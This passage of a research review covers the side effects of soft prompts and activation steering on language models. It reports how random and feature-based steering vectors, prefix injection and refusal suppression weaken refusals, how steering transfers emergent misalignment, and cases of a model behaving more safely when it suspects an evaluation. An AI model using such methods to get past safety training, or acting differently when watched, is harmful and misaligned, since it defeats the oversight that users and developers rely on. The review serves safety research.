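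Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to turn soft prompts into text. When used as prompts, the translations kept an average of 32% of the original performance. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes asking the model itself to describe the soft prompt, then building a description of five to ten sentences by testing possible continuations one sentence at a time. A description that keeps a third of the performance contains some information about the task, but it could easily leave out a side effect.

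### Measured side effects of learned prefixes

Testing the model's behaviour is the most direct way to find a prefix's side effects, but few researchers have done so. In the broadest comparison, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations. They used prompt tuning, the related P-tuning, LoRA, and IA3, which trains scaling factors inside the layers.

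Fairness was measured with questions such as who is bad at maths, asked after a short story about a boy and a girl. If the story doesn't give the answer, the correct response is that nobody can tell. Both soft-prompt methods lowered accuracy, whether or not the story contained the answer, while IA3 caused no significant loss. The soft-prompt methods also tended to lower safety scores, and P-tuning did so in all eleven categories of harm.

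All the methods used the same training data, so the data alone can't explain the difference. The training settings could explain some of it, although changing the length of the soft prompts did not reverse the overall pattern. The averages leave out 19 trained models that could no longer hold a coherent conversation, so they may understate the worst results. Taraghi and colleagues did not test deep prefixes because the software they used did not support them for some of the models.

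There is some evidence that deep prefixes do less damage than other methods. *Preserving Pre-trained Representation Space* (2024) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, prefix-tuning preserved what the model had learned in pretraining better than LoRA or full fine-tuning. Prefix-tuning also produced more detailed image captions than full fine-tuning. This is consistent with the fairness results, because a model could keep its general knowledge and still answer questions about social groups less carefully. The two studies also used different kinds of prefix and different models.

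Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, trained soft prompts to make models call valid logical arguments invalid while leaving their other correct answers alone. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the soft prompts changed 72% to 90% of the correct "valid" answers and at most 0.1% of the correct "invalid" ones.

The model had become biased towards one answer, although the change looks precise. It now said "invalid" at least 97% of the time, so its answers to arguments that really were invalid stayed the same. Adding a fixed bonus to the score for "invalid", without a soft prompt, changed 78.3% of the targeted answers and none of the others. A test that counts only how many other answers stay correct can therefore miss a very broad side effect.

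Chen also applied these soft prompts to a related question, whether a set of statements can all be true together. On Gemma 4 31B, one set of soft prompts changed almost none of the answers that would have shown the learned bias carrying over, but made 42.1% of the correct answers in the other category wrong. Random soft prompts also had side effects on the original task, where they changed fewer than 1% of Gemma's targeted answers but made up to 9.7% of the others wrong.

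Simply adding positions to the input can also change a model's activations. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) compared learned prefixes with meaningless padding of the same length when Gemma 2 2B labelled online comments. The padding changed the activations considerably and made the model worse at the task. A large change in activations is therefore weak evidence about what a prefix has learned, or about its side effects, unless researchers also measure the effect of padding.

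Deep prefixes have probably had little attention because few people still use them. Taraghi and colleagues examined 49,982 adapted models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that 48,007 used LoRA and only 608 used prefix-tuning. Yang and colleagues compared the side effects of 23 methods, which included text prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning, but no learned prefix of any kind. Nobody seems to have built a cross-effect matrix for learned prefixes.

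The forecasting method would not transfer easily to prefixes, because it needs a single vector to represent the intervention. The obvious candidate is the average change that a prefix makes to the activations. Aleksandrov and colleagues added this average to a model without the prefix. Adding it once did no better than adding a random vector of the same length, and adding it at every generated token recovered only about 9% of the prefix's benefit. But adding the particular change for each input reproduced most of the difference in next-token probabilities between the prefix and an optimised text prompt. A prefix's effect depends heavily on the input, so its side effects probably do too, and each kind of input would need a separate forecast.

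## Does steering weaken a model's safety training?

In several experiments, steering vectors with no obvious connection to safety made models comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. This is more serious than the stylistic side effects described so far, because developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and rely on that training to keep working when an operator steers tone or format.

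### Random vectors and harmless features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Without steering, the models complied with none of them. The researchers drew 1,000 random vectors per model and added each to a middle layer, scaled to 50% or 75% of the average activation length. With these vectors added, Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%.

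A judge model counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text did not inflate these figures. Steering at the strength used for Llama lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than 1%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem. Llama's compliance ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder. These did no better, again producing 4.6% compliance. They stress that 817 of the 1,000 features broke at least one refusal. That count is less surprising than it sounds, because 4.6% of 100 requests is an average of 4.6 successes per feature, and if successes were scattered at random, about 99% of the features would have at least one.

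More worryingly, the labels of the most effective features, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options", gave no warning. No feature worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked in one category often failed in the others. Testing a new vector on a few harmful requests could therefore easily miss the ones it affects.

A random vector can weaken refusals indirectly. In a space of thousands of dimensions, it lies almost at right angles to any given direction, so it barely pushes against the refusal direction. But adding a vector 75% as long as the activation, at right angles to it, shrinks the original content to 80% of its size after normalisation, and any signal that the request is harmful shrinks too. Korznikov and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that steering disrupts the middle-layer computation that leads to a refusal. Steering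 late layers had much less effect.

Ong and colleagues' random control had almost no effect, but it was also far weaker. Their usual vector on Gemma-3-4B was about 2% as long as a typical activation, so the stronger random vector would be about 15% as long. Relative lengths may not be quite comparable across models, but the gap is large enough to explain much of the disagreement.

### Difference-of-means vectors and text attacks

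In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited the kind of vector that developers use more often. They computed differences of means for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and a survival instinct, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They ran JailbreakBench with plain requests and with two simple text attacks. One, prefix injection, dictates how the answer should begin. The other, refusal suppression, forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

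Steering raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. Without a text attack, the changes were usually below 15 points, so steering caused most of its harm by helping weak text attacks succeed.

A behaviour's name did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect safety. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models easier to attack, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to attack. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

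The table shows the average size of the change in attack success, up or down, across all behaviours and strengths.

| Change in attack success (points) | No attack | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Li, Fastowski and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering, but this holds only under attack, and with prefix injection the effect peaked at 14 billion parameters. They also multiplied each raw vector by the same factors in every model, without adjusting for the length of the activations. Some of the apparent growth with size could therefore come from steering that was stronger relative to the activations.

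A vector can lower attack success by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. On the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made attacks less successful but sharply increased false refusals (refusals of harmless requests). A vector for self-awareness made attacks more successful and reduced false refusals. An evaluator who measured only attack success would have rated the first vector as an improvement.

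### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the damage?

Li, Fastowski and colleagues traced these changes to the refusal direction. To find it, they took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at each layer, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusals. They measured each steering vector's cosine similarity to this direction and how fast attack success rose as they increased the vector's strength.

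Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made attacks more successful. On Qwen2.5-7B with prefix injection, each 0.1 drop in cosine similarity to that direction was associated with an extra 12.5 points of attack success per unit of steering strength. For prefix injection, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variance in five of the six models, but only 2% in Qwen2.5-3B.

A correlation across nine vectors could have some other cause, so the researchers also removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering with it. This shrank the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If the overlap were the only cause, nearly all of the change should have disappeared.

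Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, and they removed only one. Later layers may also rebuild the component they removed. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a similar result for other behaviours. A steering vector could still induce an unintended behaviour after the experimenters removed that behaviour's direction from it.

Ong and colleagues measured refusal as one column of their cross-effect matrix and found no useful link between similarity to the refusal direction and the effect on refusal. If similarity predicted the effect, the correlation should have been clearly positive, but it was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models, and the margins of error ruled out anything above 0.19. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found almost no similarity between their harmful features and a known refusal direction.

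Several differences in method help to explain the conflict:

- **What they measured.** The audit counted unsafe answers to plainly harmful requests, and found its largest effects under attack. Ong and colleagues averaged their refusal scores over all 96 prompts, of which only 16 were borderline-harmful. If a vector changed the score by 0.6 points on those 16 and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by 0.1, about the smallest effect their design could detect.
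- **Which vectors they used.** The audit's nine behaviours mostly concern an AI system's character and values. The cross-effect study compared 46 to 51 vectors per model, many for ordinary habits such as giving examples. With only nine vectors, a few that strongly overlap with refusal can produce a high correlation.
- **How they found the refusal direction.** The audit selected a direction for its power to control refusals. Ong and colleagues built theirs like their other vectors, from prompts that encourage or discourage the behaviour.

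The findings are compatible if strong overlap with the refusal direction suggests a risk but weak overlap doesn't rule it out. A vector can weaken refusals without pointing against the refusal direction. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Steering changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, where a model usually either begins a refusal or commits to an answer. A vector for a structured output format could make the model less likely to begin with a refusal by making another opening more likely. The researchers also found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones.

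### Vectors taken from narrowly fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first found this when a model they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to open-ended questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector could transfer this effect to a model without that fine-tuning.

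They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 6,000 coding requests and averaged the difference between the two models' activations. They then added the resulting vector to the original model at a strength of 3 while it processed the prompt and began its answer. They tested on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300 prompts). The table gives the percentage of answers that were both harmful and coherent.

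| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
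| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every row, and Cao and colleagues conclude that it is the greater risk. But a steering strength of 3 adds three times the average change that fine-tuning made, and the researchers added it at two to four successive layers, so the additions could build up. The comparison shows that steering can produce more harmful answers than fine-tuning, but not whether it would at a matched strength.

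In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, which used different layers from those in the table, harmful answers to StrongREJECT rose and then fell as steering strength increased.

| Steering strength | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and coherent answers (%) | 0.3 | 8.6 | 37.4 | 12.8 | 0.0 |

At a strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but at 5 only four were, so the fall was not a return to safety. Small differences between these rates may not mean much, because the paper gives both 23.3% and 33.6% for what appears to be the same setting of this model.

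A control vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and nearly all of its answers were coherent. This suggests that the content of the insecure-code vector matters, but the researchers did not give the two vectors equal length, so the control may have steered the model less strongly. The secure-code model itself gave harmful answers to 9.9% of StrongREJECT prompts and 15.0% of HEx-PHI prompts. Even harmless fine-tuning had weakened its refusals, and the averaged vector did not reproduce this effect.

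Both benchmarks measure compliance with harmful requests, which is narrower than emergent misalignment. A model that had merely stopped refusing harmful requests would score highly even if it never did anything harmful unprompted. Conversely, Cao and colleagues note that a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harm. Their results are therefore better evidence of weakened refusals than of a change in how the model behaves when not asked for anything harmful.

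Some evidence supports the broader effect. In a 2025 blog post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky trained a steering vector on a single example. Adding it made the model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

Such vectors may not share a common "misalignment direction". In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from versions of OLMo-3.1-32B fine-tuned on different data. The directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from it raised the rate to 15.3%. A safeguard built from one misaligned model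 could therefore make another more misaligned.

### Learning which part of a vector to remove

Removing the standard refusal direction from a steering vector had undone only a fraction of the damage. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead trained a direction for this purpose. Their method, CAST, replaces the steering vector v with

v* = v − (v·r)r,

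where r is a learned vector of length 1. Training adjusts r to minimise

L(safety) + λ₁ [L(effect) − ε] + λ₂ L(false refusals).

The first term is lower when, on harmful requests, the steered model gives refusal words at least as much probability as the unsteered model does. The second measures how much the repaired vector's effect on the target behaviour differs from the original's, with a tolerance of ε. The third penalises extra refusals of harmless requests. Training raises each of the weights λ₁ and λ₂ while its limit is exceeded and lowers it otherwise, so training improves safety only as far as the two limits allow.

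Li and Kasneci repaired vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They chose these behaviours because steering changes them reliably. They trained r on plain harmful requests and three simple text attacks, then tested it on those and on three attacks that were more sophisticated. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the rate for the worst combination of behaviour and attack in brackets.

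| Attack success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The repair also worked against the three kinds of attack left out of training. For every model, attack and strength, the attack success rate averaged over behaviours was at most five points above the unsteered rate.

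The repaired vectors kept most of their intended steering effect. On average, they had 105% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B and 113% on Llama. On Qwen2.5-14B the average was 88%, and steering towards a behaviour kept only about 75%. False refusals did not increase on ordinary instructions. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, they rose by up to 4.2 points on Llama compared with the original vectors. The original vectors had lowered Llama's false refusals along with its safety, so much of this increase was a return towards the unsteered rate.

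Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part, but their control experiments suggest that the separation is delicate. When they dropped both limits while repairing Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the steering effect reversed. When they removed two learned directions from a power-seeking vector instead of one, attack success fell slightly further, but the vector lost more than half of its steering effect.

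The formula can also add a component that v did not have. Suppose v is (1, 0) and the learned r is (0.8, 0.6). The repaired vector is then (0.36, −0.48), which pushes along the second axis although v did not. Training could in principle add a push towards refusal in this way, which may help explain why attack success on both Qwen models fell below the unsteered rate. It cannot be the whole explanation, because reversing the repaired vector should then have weakened refusals, and it did not. It is still unexplained why the repaired vectors protect the model in both directions.

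### Did steering reveal the behaviour or cause it?

Damage to refusals also complicates safety tests that use steering to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but unsafe behaviour increased when Anthropic used steering to suppress this suspicion, and one vector produced a misalignment rate of 8%.

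The model may have been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests, in which case the 8% is closer to how it would act in real use. Or the vector may have damaged the model's safety training, and would have done so even if the model had never suspected a test. The refusal experiments make the second explanation plausible, since random vectors alone raised harmful compliance from zero to around 4% in small open models. Those figures do not transfer directly to Claude, which is a different kind of model and faced different tests, but they do mean that a rise from near zero is not enough to show which explanation is right.

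As with a steered model's reports about itself, testers can check for general disturbance by repeating the test with unrelated vectors of the same length, such as random ones. The comparison has to allow for selection, because effects vary widely between vectors. Korznikov and colleagues' average feature broke 4.6 refusals out of 100, while their most effective one broke 35. The worst result among several evaluation-awareness vectors should therefore be compared with the worst among an equal number of random ones.

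Testing random vectors cannot rule out damage caused by what a particular steering vector represents. Suppose testers build the steering vector by contrasting obvious safety tests with realistic conversations. Safety tests contain many more harmful requests, so the vector may partly represent harmfulness. Subtracting it would then make the model less likely to recognise harmful requests as well as tests. A random vector has no such component, so testing one would not reveal this problem.

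Reversing the vector would not settle the question either. The model might well behave better because it was more aware of being evaluated, but the reversal could also improve its behaviour directly, since the audit of difference-of-means vectors found that reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on attack success. A more useful control is to build the vector from tests and conversations that contain equally harmful requests. Testers can also check whether misbehaviour increases mainly in scenarios where the unsteered model showed signs of suspecting a test. An equal increase in scenarios it had taken to be real would suggest that steering had damaged its safety training.

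The strongest confirmation would come from a test without steering. If testers rewrite a scenario so that the model no longer takes it for a test, and the model then misbehaves, the steering vector cannot be the cause. If they failed to find such a scenario, that would be weaker evidence, because their rewrites may not have been convincing enough.
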